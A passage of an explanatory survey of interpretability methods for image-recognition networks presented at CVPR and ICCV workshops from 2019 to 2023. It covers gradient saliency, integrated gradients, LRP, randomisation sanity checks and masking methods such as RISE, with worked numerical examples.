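# Interpretability methods for visual recognition networks at the CVPR and ICCV workshops, 2019 to 2023

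## How recognition networks work and where their explanations were discussed

An image-recognition network is a program that receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "husky" or "school bus". Training adjusts millions of numerical weights on labelled photographs until the right class tends to score highest, so no one writes the network's rules by hand. Anyone with the file can inspect every weight, but hardly any weight means anything to a person on its own. Interpretability methods are attempts to explain what such a network does in terms people understand. Many produce a heatmap, an image-sized map of how much each region mattered to the output. Others describe what one part of the network responds to, or change the network's design so that people can follow how it works.

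From 2019 to 2023, researchers regularly presented interpretability methods for visual recognition networks at workshops of the yearly Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) and the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), held every other year. The methods work in very different ways, but with all of them it is uncertain whether an explanation describes what the network computes or only looks convincing.

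### A photograph in a convolutional network

A colour photograph of a husky in snow, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, enters a recognition network as 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Convolutional networks were the standard design for image recognition through the 2010s. Their first layer is a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, has 64 filters in its first layer. Each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights.

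The network places a filter over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. A large sum means this part of the image resembles the filter's pattern, perhaps an edge with light on the left and dark on the right. The network then shifts the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The grid of sums, here 112 by 112, is called a feature map, and 64 filters produce 64 feature maps. The network then rescales the values and sets the negative ones to zero.

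The next step, pooling, replaces each small neighbourhood of a feature map with a single number, usually the largest or the average. In ResNet-50 this shrinks the maps to 56 by 56. Later layers repeat the pattern, but their filters slide over the feature maps of the layer below instead of over pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and to parts of objects. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 feature maps of only 7 by 7 cells, so heatmaps that start from this layer are coarse. Each cell sits over a square of about 32 by 32 pixels in the photograph, although its value depends on a much larger area.

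To reach a verdict, the network averages each of the 2,048 maps into one number, a_k, and gives every class c its own weight w_k^c for each of them:

s_c = b_c + Σ_k w_k^c a_k

Here b_c is a constant that the network learns for the class, and s_c is the class score before conversion to a probability, which the literature calls a logit. The conversion, softmax, divides the exponential of one class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes:

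p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

An explanation of a class's score can differ from an explanation of its probability. Suppose "husky" scores 8, "wolf" scores 7 and all other classes are negligible. The probability of "husky" is then 0.73. If the wolf score drops to 5, the probability of "husky" rises to 0.95, even though the husky score stays at 8. A method that explains the probability will therefore pick up evidence against wolves as well as evidence for huskies.

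Many explanation methods use the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. This gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each input value, and each number is the rate at which the score would change if that input rose slightly while the rest stayed fixed. If the entry for one red value is 0.3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same algorithm to compute the rates of change with respect to the weights. The gradient is accurate only for very small changes, so where a score has levelled off, it can be close to zero even for pixels whose removal would sharply lower the score.

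### The same photograph in a vision transformer

Google researchers proposed a different design, the vision transformer, in 2020. Its common base version cuts the husky photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 14 to a side. A learned linear map turns each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers, and the network adds to it a vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also puts a class token, which belongs to no patch, in front of the others. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers.

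Each layer moves information between tokens by means of attention. From every token i the layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, all by multiplication with learned matrices. The weight with which token i draws on token j depends on how well the query of the one matches the key of the other:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors, 64 in this version. The weights for each token i sum to one. The layer adds up all the values v_j in proportion to these weights and combines the result with what token i already held, after which a small ordinary network processes each token separately. Twelve such attention calculations, called heads, run side by side in every layer. At the end the classifier computes all the class scores from the class token alone.

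Attention lets a patch of sky in one corner affect a patch of fur in another from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter in an early layer covers only neighbouring pixels. The 144 sets of attention weights for each photograph look like heatmaps, but they are easy to over-read. After a layer or two, the token that began as the dog's ear carries information from all over the image, so a large weight on it no longer shows that the ear mattered.

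### What there is to explain

Researchers usually explain a single prediction, such as why a network classified a photograph as a husky, with a heatmap. To explain the model as a whole, including how it recognizes huskies in general, they examine its units (individual channels or neurons that might each have a meaning) or measure how far a class depends on a human concept. Even a hundred husky heatmaps do not explain this general behavior by themselves, because someone still has to find what they have in common, and a map that marks the dog's head does not show whether its shape or its fur affected the prediction.

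Methods also differ in whether they are applied after training or built into the network. Post-hoc methods explain a finished network from outside, so they can be used on systems already in service. However, the explanation is a second calculation, which can misrepresent the first. Other networks are interpretable by design, such as one that must classify a bird by comparing its parts with stored examples. The explanation is then supposed to be a step of the computation itself. This approach requires a new training run and sometimes reduces accuracy. The claim that the explanation is part of the computation also needs checking, since people see only a picture of that step. The call for papers for the explainability workshop at CVPR (2026) lists the two approaches as separate topics.

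### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person.

Suppose nearly every husky in the training photographs stood in snow, and the network learned to treat bright, smooth ground as strong evidence for the class. It labels our photograph correctly, and a heatmap method highlights the dog, which looks right to anyone who sees the map. But the husky score drops sharply when the same dog is pasted onto a lawn, and it stays high when a goat is pasted into the snow. The heatmap was therefore plausible but unfaithful. A map from a second method that marked the snow would have been faithful, though most people would take it for a malfunction.

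Looking at a heatmap cannot show whether it is faithful to the network. A sensible map may come from a sensible network, or from a method that highlights the most conspicuous object whatever the network does. When a map is absurd, either the network or the method could be at fault. Scoring heatmaps by their overlap with a person's outline of the object does not help, because on the husky photograph that score would reward the wrong map. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from altering the image or the network, or from test cases in which the right answer is known beforehand. Alterations are imperfect evidence too, because a dog pasted onto a lawn makes an odd picture, and the network's score may fall partly for that reason.

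Plausibility still matters, since even an accurate explanation is of little use if no one can understand it. Plausibility is also easier to achieve than accuracy, and easier to show on a poster.

### The workshops

A workshop at these conferences is a half-day or full-day meeting on a single topic, with its own organisers and call for papers. CVPR had 83 workshops in 2021, according to RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily*, the conference's newspaper. The Computer Vision Foundation (CVF) keeps an open archive of the papers.

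CVPR (2019), the conference's 32nd edition, was held in Long Beach, California, in June 2019, and one of its workshops was only about explanation. CVF's *Explainable AI* (2019) lists 30 papers from that workshop. Most are about convolutional networks and what their filters, features or heatmaps show, but one is on malware analysis and another is on diagnosing myotonic dystrophy from time series.

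ICCV was in Seoul that autumn, and a full-day workshop on 2 November had four invited talks. According to KAIST's *2019 ICCV Workshop on Interpreting and Explaining Visual Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), Trevor Darrell described explanation research at Berkeley, and Wojciech Samek of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute spoke on "meta-explanations" and interpretable clustering. David Bau of MIT discussed the role of individual units, and Ludwig Schubert of OpenAI moved from broad maps of a network's activations to single features and circuits, so half of the invited talks were about the inside of the network rather than heatmaps. There were 31 posters, six of which also had ten-minute talks. One poster, by Heo, Joo and Moon, was about fooling interpretations by manipulating the model. The organisers also gave political reasons for the meeting, citing a research programme that the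 American defence agency DARPA had begun in 2017 and the European data-protection regulation of 2018. They took the regulation to contain a right to explanation, a reading that lawyers dispute.

In 2020, several papers that became reference points appeared at a workshop with a broader scope than explanation. The workshop, on fair, data-efficient and trusted vision, ran at CVPR (2020) on 14 and 15 June. At least four of the 18 papers in CVF's *Fair, Data-Efficient and Trusted Computer Vision* (2020) deal with explanation. They include Score-CAM, a method for weighting feature maps, and two studies of how heatmap methods behave and how to compare them.

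For 2021 the archive has no workshop named for explanation at either conference, as CVF's *CVPR 2021 Workshops* (2021) and CVF's *ICCV 2021 Workshops* (2021) make plain. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 43 of that year's 83 CVPR workshops are in the archive. The papers, in any case, had gone elsewhere:

- CVF's *Fair, Data-Efficient, and Trusted Computer Vision* (2021) has 12 papers from the next round of the 2020 workshop, three of them on explanation.
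- CVF's *Responsible Computer Vision* (2021) has seven, including a reassessment by Poppi and colleagues of how researchers evaluate class activation maps (heatmaps made by adding up a layer's weighted feature maps).
- At ICCV, CVF's *Human-Centric Trustworthy Computer Vision* (2021) contains one relevant paper among 11, a small benchmark for post-hoc explanations.
- Two of the six papers in CVF's *Responsible Pattern Recognition and Machine Intelligence* (2021), also from ICCV, are about explainable AI: a proposal for a unified framework, and a study of people's facial expressions as they deal with explanations.

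A tutorial on interpretable vision ran for the fourth time at CVPR 2021, and its organisers claimed it had drawn more than 1,000 attendees by then.

The first workshop on Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) ran all day at CVPR in New Orleans on 20 June 2022, beginning a CVPR series dedicated to explanation. The timetable of CVPR (2022) lists the third trusted-vision workshop on the same day. CVF's *CVPR 2022 Workshops* (2022) does not list XAI4CV, and the archive has no papers from its first edition. The second edition took place in Vancouver on 19 June 2023, according to the page *Explainable AI for Computer Vision Workshop (XAI4CV)* in the computer-science bibliography dblp, and CVF's *The 2nd Explainable AI for Computer Vision Workshop* (2023) lists 17 papers.

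Comparing those 17 titles with the 30 from 2019 gives a rough idea of how interests had changed. No 2019 title mentions transformers, while two from 2023 do. The word "concept" appears in one title from 2019 and four from 2023. About three titles from 2019 indicate a test of explanations rather than a new way of making them, compared with about five from 2023. These numbers are small and titles are a crude guide, but the growing share of tests fits the worry about plausible pictures.

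ICCV's archive has no counterpart for that year. CVF's *ICCV 2023 Workshops* (2023) again lists no workshop named for explanation, and only one of the 18 papers in CVF's *ICCV Workshop on New Ideas in Vision Transformers* (2023), by Englebert and colleagues, presents an explanation method. ICCV held a workshop on explanation in October 2025, and its papers are in CVF's *Explainable Computer Vision* (2025).

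XAI4CV has continued every year, and the fifth edition met at CVPR in Denver on 3 June 2026. Its programme has 29 papers, ten with "concept" in the title. Maximilian Dreyer's tutorial covered sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The climate scientist Elizabeth Barnes, an invited speaker, argued that standard explanation methods had been hard to apply to large weather models, and that studying how a model changes during training may reveal as much as explaining the finished model.

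### How workshop papers differ from conference papers

Most of the methods and tests from these meetings come from papers that were shorter than a main-conference paper or had a quicker review, often both. The 17 papers of XAI4CV 2023 are each five to eight printed pages long, including references, and eleven of them have six pages. A main-conference paper from the same year, by Sungwon Han and colleagues in the ICCV proceedings of CVF (2023), has ten. Six pages leave room for a method and one or two experiments, but seldom for a second dataset or a wide choice of networks. Papers from the trusted-vision workshop at CVPR (2021) were longer. The workshop invited papers of five to eight pages, and the published versions have seven to eleven, about the length of a conference paper.

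Review is harder to compare because each workshop arranges its own. The main conference at ICCV (2023) reported 8,260 submissions and accepted 26.2% of them. At least three reviewers evaluated each submission, and authors could reply to the criticism. One workshop at ICCV (2023) gave its reviewers ten days and informed authors three days later, and its timetable included no stage for replies. Workshop review could still be anonymous on both sides, as it was for Responsible Computer Vision at CVPR (2021), though reviewers there did not have to read the appendices, where authors tend to put additional experiments.

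Many workshops also accept extended abstracts of two to four pages, which they leave out of the proceedings. Some of these describe work that has already passed a stricter review. For example, XAI4CV encouraged submissions of papers already accepted by the main conference to its non-proceedings track in 2026.

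## Heatmaps from gradients and relevance, 2019

The simplest heatmap for the husky photograph shows the gradient of the husky score, with a pixel brighter the more strongly the score responds to it. Simonyan and colleagues proposed this method in 2013 and coined the term "saliency map", according to *AttributionLab* (2023). Gradient heatmaps tend to look like static, with bright dots on the dog and all over the snow. Much of the work on heatmaps up to 2019 tried to remove the dots, although no one had established whether they were a fault of the method or an accurate picture of the network.

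### Three methods on a two-input network

Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with the gradient's tendency to vanish where a score has levelled off. It starts from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and fades in the photograph x in small steps. At each step it takes the gradient of the network's output F. It then averages these gradients and multiplies each entry by the amount by which that input value has changed:

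IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, because the rates of change along a path sum to the total change. If "husky" has a probability near zero for the black image and 0.73 for the photograph, the scores sum to about 0.73. A pixel with the same value in the baseline and the photograph scores zero, so with a black baseline the husky's black nose scores zero, however much the network relies on it.

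The original argument for integrated gradients was that only this method satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four revised lists that only integrated gradients satisfies. These proofs show which formula follows from which conditions, but not whether the conditions amount to a good explanation of a husky classifier.

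Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, needs no path. It treats the class score as a quantity of relevance and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use this rule for layers with ReLUs, the functions that set negative values to zero:

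R_n = Σ_m [a_n w⁺_nm / Σ_n′ a_n′ w⁺_n′m] R_m

In this rule, a_n is the activation of unit n, and w⁺_nm is its weight to unit m in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero. R_m is the relevance that has already reached unit m. A unit that supplied 60% of the positive input to m receives 60% of m's relevance, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. LRP also has other rules, including a modified one for pixels, whose values can be negative after rescaling.

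A network with two inputs and a single ReLU is enough to make the methods disagree:

s = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the score is 3 and the gradient is 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. For integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), the expression inside the brackets is 4α − 1, so the unit stays at zero for the first quarter of the path and the gradient is (2, −1) for the rest. The average gradients are 1.5 and −0.75, and multiplying them by 3 and 2 gives 4.5 and −1.5. The LRP rule assigns all the relevance to x₁ because only x₁ has a positive weight.

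| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| LRP, positive weights only | 3 | 0 | 3 |

This form of LRP gives x₂ no relevance, even though setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 3 to 5. The gradient has the correct sign for x₂ but describes only the effect of a tiny change. If a further ReLU caps the score at 2, both entries of the gradient drop to zero, because small changes to the inputs no longer affect the score. Integrated gradients still gives 3 and −1, which sum to the capped score.

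### The randomisation tests

Each method defines importance differently, and researchers had often chosen among them by visual appeal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether visual appeal was a reliable guide. Their first test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and compares the heatmaps before and after. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the last to the first, and also one at a time. A network with random weights cannot recognize objects, so a heatmap that reflects what the network learned should change.

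The second test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot depend on the relation between images and labels.

The weight test covered Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The label test covered only the smaller networks. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a class activation method, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which yields unusually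 crisp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, failed the same way.

Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient × input, and the rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, as in many published heatmaps, the outline of the bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so the photograph remains visible in the heatmap whatever the network computes. One common form of LRP has the same problem, because it is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks without bias terms.

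Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, and its output was strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. They explained the similarity by analyzing a network with one convolutional filter. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are active. This pattern of activity stays the same across uniform areas and changes at edges, so the gradient traces outlines even when the filter is random.

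These results, published a year before the 2019 workshops, were troubling because some of the best-looking heatmaps were plausible but not faithful, and they were already in use. Adebayo and colleagues cite a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images that relied on guided backpropagation. However, the tests were better for ruling methods out than for confirming them, because a map of meaningless numbers computed from the weights would pass.

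*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes even the rejection of methods that failed the weight test. Its experiments indicate that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains one obvious object, a method has little else to highlight, so the picture may be the reason a trained and a random network give similar maps. The modified tests therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and their maps differed from those of a random network. These tests gave no reason to prefer either method.

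The two sets of results may be compatible. Guided backpropagation could highlight the right object of two while taking the detail inside that object mostly from the photograph. It could then show which object a network relied on, but not whether the dog's fur or its shape mattered.

### Where the dots come from

In the ICCV workshop paper *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) criticized researchers for building many methods on untested explanations of the noise. One explanation was that the noisy dots mark pixels that matter to the network. Another was that ReLUs and pooling make the gradient jump between almost identical images. A third was that important pixels get small gradients when the network's score has levelled off. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes gradients that fluctuate more sharply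 as networks get deeper, until they resemble white noise. The usual remedy for these fluctuations, from *SmoothGrad* (2017), is to make many copies of the photograph, add random noise to each, and average the resulting gradient maps.

Kim and colleagues tested the first explanation on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They covered the top-left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values and trained a network on the altered images. Accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient maps were non-zero all over the patch. They concluded that gradient maps can be misleading.

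That conclusion is too strong. The patch was irrelevant to the task, but the network may still have responded to it. In the quantitative version of the experiment, every training image had the same patch, so training did not teach the network to ignore changes there. A gradient that shows sensitivity to the patch may therefore be correct, in which case the fault is in the network.

They proposed that the network's ReLUs let irrelevant features through along with relevant ones, and that the backward pass then amplifies the traces of the irrelevant ones layer by layer. In 100 images, they marked the object and switched off activations inside or outside it. Switching off the object's features reduced the correct class's lead more than switching off background features did, although, judging by eye, they found that the feature maps seemed to keep both kinds about equally often.

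The method they built on this, Rectified Gradient, lets the gradient pass through a unit only if the unit's activation multiplied by its gradient exceeds a threshold. In most of their pictures the threshold was the 98th percentile of the layer, so the gradient passed through about 2% of the units. At the end, the method multiplies the result by the input and drops negative values. With the threshold at zero, this is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, and guided backpropagation had done poorly in the randomisation tests. Kim and colleagues argued that a high threshold removes the flaw, and their maps usually changed when a tiny alteration to an image changed the network's answer. They did not randomise the weights in their main experiments.

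They also replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy is better, since removing important pixels should reduce it. Rectified Gradient scored 0.5385, gradient × input 0.5408, a random order 0.5562 and the plain gradient 0.5568. With three networks per setting, the gap between the first two is too small to be meaningful. The reverse test, which replaced the lowest-ranked pixels, separated the methods more clearly. Rectified Gradient scored 0.3382, the next-best method 0.3928 and a random order 0.4438, again with lower being better. The plain gradient, which had passed the randomisation tests, did no better than a random order in either test.

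A year later, *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) traced a bias in the method to its final multiplication by the input. ImageNet pixel values are centred on zero, so mid-tones are close to zero and multiplying by them almost erases those areas from the map, as happened with great grey owls. The paper proposed leaving out the multiplication.

Kiritoshi, Tanno and Izumitani (2019), in *L1-Norm Gradient Penalty for Noise Reduction of Attribution Maps*, a four-page CVPR workshop paper, changed the network's training instead of the map to reduce noise. They attributed much of the noise to batch normalisation, a standard step that recentres the values passing between layers. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) later gave a reason this would matter. Recentring around zero effectively randomises the signs of the next layer's inputs, and those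 signs decide whether each input's contribution counts for or against a class.

Kiritoshi and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss based on the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its absolute values. The penalty shrinks small and large entries with equal force, so it tends to push many to zero and leave only a few. The SmoothGrad paper had already suggested penalising the gradient in this way. The method requires retraining, and Kiritoshi and colleagues evaluated it only on CIFAR-10, which is little evidence of how it performs on full-sized photographs. But the map it produces is still a plain gradient, so a sparse map means that the network is insensitive to most pixels, which is not guaranteed when a filter is applied afterwards.

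### Maps that ignore the class

Some heatmaps hardly change when a different class is chosen. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the chosen class and zero for all others, then, under the positive-weight rule, traces back whatever activated the network. In a photograph of a zebra beside an elephant, the map for "zebra" highlights much of the elephant. An earlier variant, contrastive LRP, subtracts an equal amount of relevance for every other class, whether or not that class is in the picture.

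Iwana and colleagues made the subtraction depend on the class probabilities by starting from the gradient of the softmax. The chosen class, with probability p_t, starts with relevance p_t(1 − p_t), and every other class n starts with −p_t p_n. If a network gives "husky" 0.7, "wolf" 0.2 and "school bus" 0.1, the starting values for explaining "husky" are 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. These sum to zero, and twice as much relevance is subtracted from features shared with wolves as from features shared with buses. The ordinary LRP rules then carry the starting values back to the pixels.

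They tested this on VGG16, a 16-layer network, with 50,000 ImageNet images. For each heatmap, they covered a small square of the image around the map's highest point, at most 9 by 9 pixels, and measured how much the class's probability fell. For the true class, their method beat the other forms of LRP at every size, but Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better with squares at least five pixels wide. They then repeated the test for the class that the network ranked second, often a less prominent object in the same picture, and their method did best at every size. Covering the highest point of a plain LRP map raised the second class's probability, which suggests that the point lay on the main object.

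The second test is more informative, since a method can do well on the first by highlighting whatever is most conspicuous. But it somewhat favours Iwana and colleagues, because their method starts from the probability that the test measures. They report that their maps were poor when the object filled the image or was a minor part of the scene, as with chocolate sauce. Guided Grad-CAM did best on the first test, though it had failed the randomisation tests a year earlier. Evidently a map can place a single point on the right object even when its details depend little on the network's weights.

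### Gradients and the ways real images vary

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022, presented at the workshops in 2023), Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues asked what separates a readable gradient map from a noisy one. Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible grids of pixel values. A few kinds of small change, such as thickening a pen stroke, turn one realistic image into another, but most only add speckle. Realistic images form the image manifold, and the directions of change that stay within it at a given image form its tangent space. The paper's hypothesis is that the more a heatmap lies along these directions, the better it works as an explanation.

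Treating the heatmap as a vector, they divide the length of its component in the tangent space by its full length, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The true manifold of photographs is unknown, so for handwritten digits they trained a generative network with ten adjustable factors and used it to generate a new dataset whose tangent spaces they could compute exactly. For harder data, including chest X-rays and retinal scans, they had to estimate the manifold from a network that compresses and reconstructs images. A random direction scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of factors and d is the number of pixels. For the digits, this is √(10/1024), or about 0.1.

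The plain gradient scored 0.31 on the digits and gradient × input scored 0.40. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient × input all beat the plain gradient on each of the real-image tasks, though their order varied. Splitting each map into the part inside the tangent space and the remainder gave the clearest pictures. The part inside had visible structure, such as negative scores where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8, and the remainder was scattered spots.

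Bordt and colleagues then showed people pairs of maps without mentioning explanations. In 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10, participants chose gradient × input as highlighting the object better 217 times and the plain gradient 36 times. In 600 comparisons of two randomly chosen maps of the same digit, they judged the better-aligned map more structured 315 times and the other map 143 times. These answers are evidence only of plausibility, because no one asked participants whether the maps matched the network.

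High accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier's gradients align with the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier can make no errors while nearly half its gradients lie in the tangent space and nearly half lie at right angles to it. On the digits, alignment rose early in training, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, prevented the decline and raised the alignment score to 0.68. At that score, the component of the gradient outside the tangent space is still longer than the component inside it, at about 0.73 of the gradient's total length.

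They present alignment as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. A random direction within the tangent space looks structured but is unrelated to the network, so it fails the randomisation test. The claim that alignment is necessary is more debatable. They would not call the scattered spots an explanation even if the network depended on them heavily. That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand a diagnosis, but someone checking whether a network can be fooled needs to know about those dependencies, and a map that omits them is less faithful.

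### Use and assessment in 2025 and 2026

Gradient maps are now often one part of a larger method. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses them to show which parts of a training image influenced a prediction on a test image, and smooths them by averaging over about 50 noisy copies. The cause of the noise is still uncertain in that paper, as it was for Kim and colleagues in 2019. Smoothing is now also applied to relevance methods, and *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) provides theory for averaged LRP maps.

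Changing the network has also remained popular. *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, 2024) adds a penalty to adversarial training to encourage sparse and connected maps, combining the ideas of Kiritoshi and Bordt. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses adversarial training and also smooths the feature maps.

Evaluation of heatmaps has become more quantitative, but no single standard has emerged. The 2025 paper on averaged LRP lists well over a dozen works that propose quality measures, and notes that doing well on one often means doing worse on another. Results can also depend on how much detail a test requires. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports a test that arranges several photographs in a grid and checks whether the heatmap falls on the right one. Integrated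 gradients did badly at first, but blurring its maps with a window 257 pixels wide raised its score above Grad-CAM's. That much blurring erases the fine detail that was the main attraction of pixel-level maps.

Researchers still use the randomisation test as a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascading version to a new transformer, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test cannot support that conclusion, because it only rules out maps that do not depend on the weights.

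*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a measure of heatmap cleanliness that rises as estimated noise falls. The paper's new form of integrated gradients scores much higher on this measure than the original and SmoothGrad. A blank map would score even higher, so the measure is informative only alongside the paper's tests of fidelity, localisation and stability.

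## Heatmaps found by covering parts of the image, 2019

Covering part of the photograph and running the network again directly tests the effect of a larger change, whereas gradients describe only the effects of tiny ones. If the husky score falls when a grey square hides the dog's head, the head probably mattered. The experiment needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any network design. Its results depend on which regions the researcher covers and what replaces them.

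The simplest procedure slides a grey square across the image and records how much the network's class score falls at each position. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time requires 169 runs of the network. Moving the square one pixel at a time requires 37,249 runs.

Covering one square at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose the husky photograph has four patches: the head, the body and two patches of snow. The network gives "husky" a probability of 0.9 when the head and any snow are visible, 0.6 for snow without the head, 0.3 for the head without snow, and 0 for neither. The body makes no difference. Covering the head lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, but covering either patch of snow changes nothing, because the other patch is still visible. The heatmap therefore marks only the head, although snow is the network's strongest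 evidence.

### Random masks

Covering several regions at once exposes this kind of redundancy. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, divides the image into superpixels (small regions of similar colour) and hides random subsets of them. It then fits a linear model to the network's outputs:

f(z) ≈ w₀ + Σ_i w_i z_i

Here z_i is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and w_i is the region's importance. Images closer to the original count more in the fit. For the four-patch network, a fit that counts all 16 combinations equally gives 0.3 to the head, 0.3 to each patch of snow and 0 to the body. But a fit that relies almost entirely on images with one covered patch gives the same misleading answer as the sliding square, so the explanation depends on how strongly the fit favors images close to the original.

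Khorram, Lawson and Li (2021), in *iGOS++*, attribute LIME's use of superpixels to the need to avoid adversarial masks, which change the output by exploiting quirks of the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that superpixels may not capture the right regions, and that a linear model may be a poor match for a complicated network. Their own method needs neither. It defines the importance of a pixel λ as the network's average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible:

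S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

I is the image, M is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, so hidden pixels turn black. If every patch of the husky photograph is visible half the time, the head and both patches of snow score 0.75. The body doesn't affect the output, but it still scores 0.6, the average output over all masks, so only the differences between scores are informative.

Hiding pixels independently would allow 2^50,176 different masks, and speckled masks can cause large, spurious changes in the output. RISE therefore draws a small random grid, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. The enlarged masks contain values between 0 and 1, so the formula can be read as a plain average only approximately, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes.

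In one example, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" marked a black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the training data contained few black sheep. Score-CAM later used masking to weight feature maps.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues also covered parts of the image to test heatmaps from any method. They wanted a measure that does not depend on people's outlines of objects, since a network may recognise cars partly by the road.

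The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, where pixels are removed from most to least important according to the heatmap. A lower score is better. For the insertion score, pixels are added in the same order to an image without detail, so a larger area is better.

For example, one heatmap of the four-patch photograph, a "dog map", ranks the patches head, body, snow, snow, while a "snow map" ranks them snow, snow, head, body.

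| Patches removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog map, deletion | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| Snow map, deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4125 |
| Dog map, insertion | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4875 |
| Snow map, insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6375 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area is a quarter of the sum of the five probabilities, with the first and last halved. The snow map's deletion score is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0 + 0) = 0.4125. The snow map does better than the dog map on both scores, even though the dog map would look more sensible to most people.

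The calculation assumes that a covered patch contributes nothing. Petsiuk and colleagues knew this was doubtful. If they revealed an oval region on a plain canvas, the network might classify it as a balloon, so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. They noted that the blurred canvas also gave every method a higher insertion score.

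### I-GOS: searching for the mask

If a good heatmap is one whose top pixels make the class score collapse, a program can search for that mask directly. Fong and Vedaldi did this in 2017. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, made the search faster with a method called I-GOS, which they also presented at the CVPR explanation workshop that year. Both methods look for the mask M that minimises

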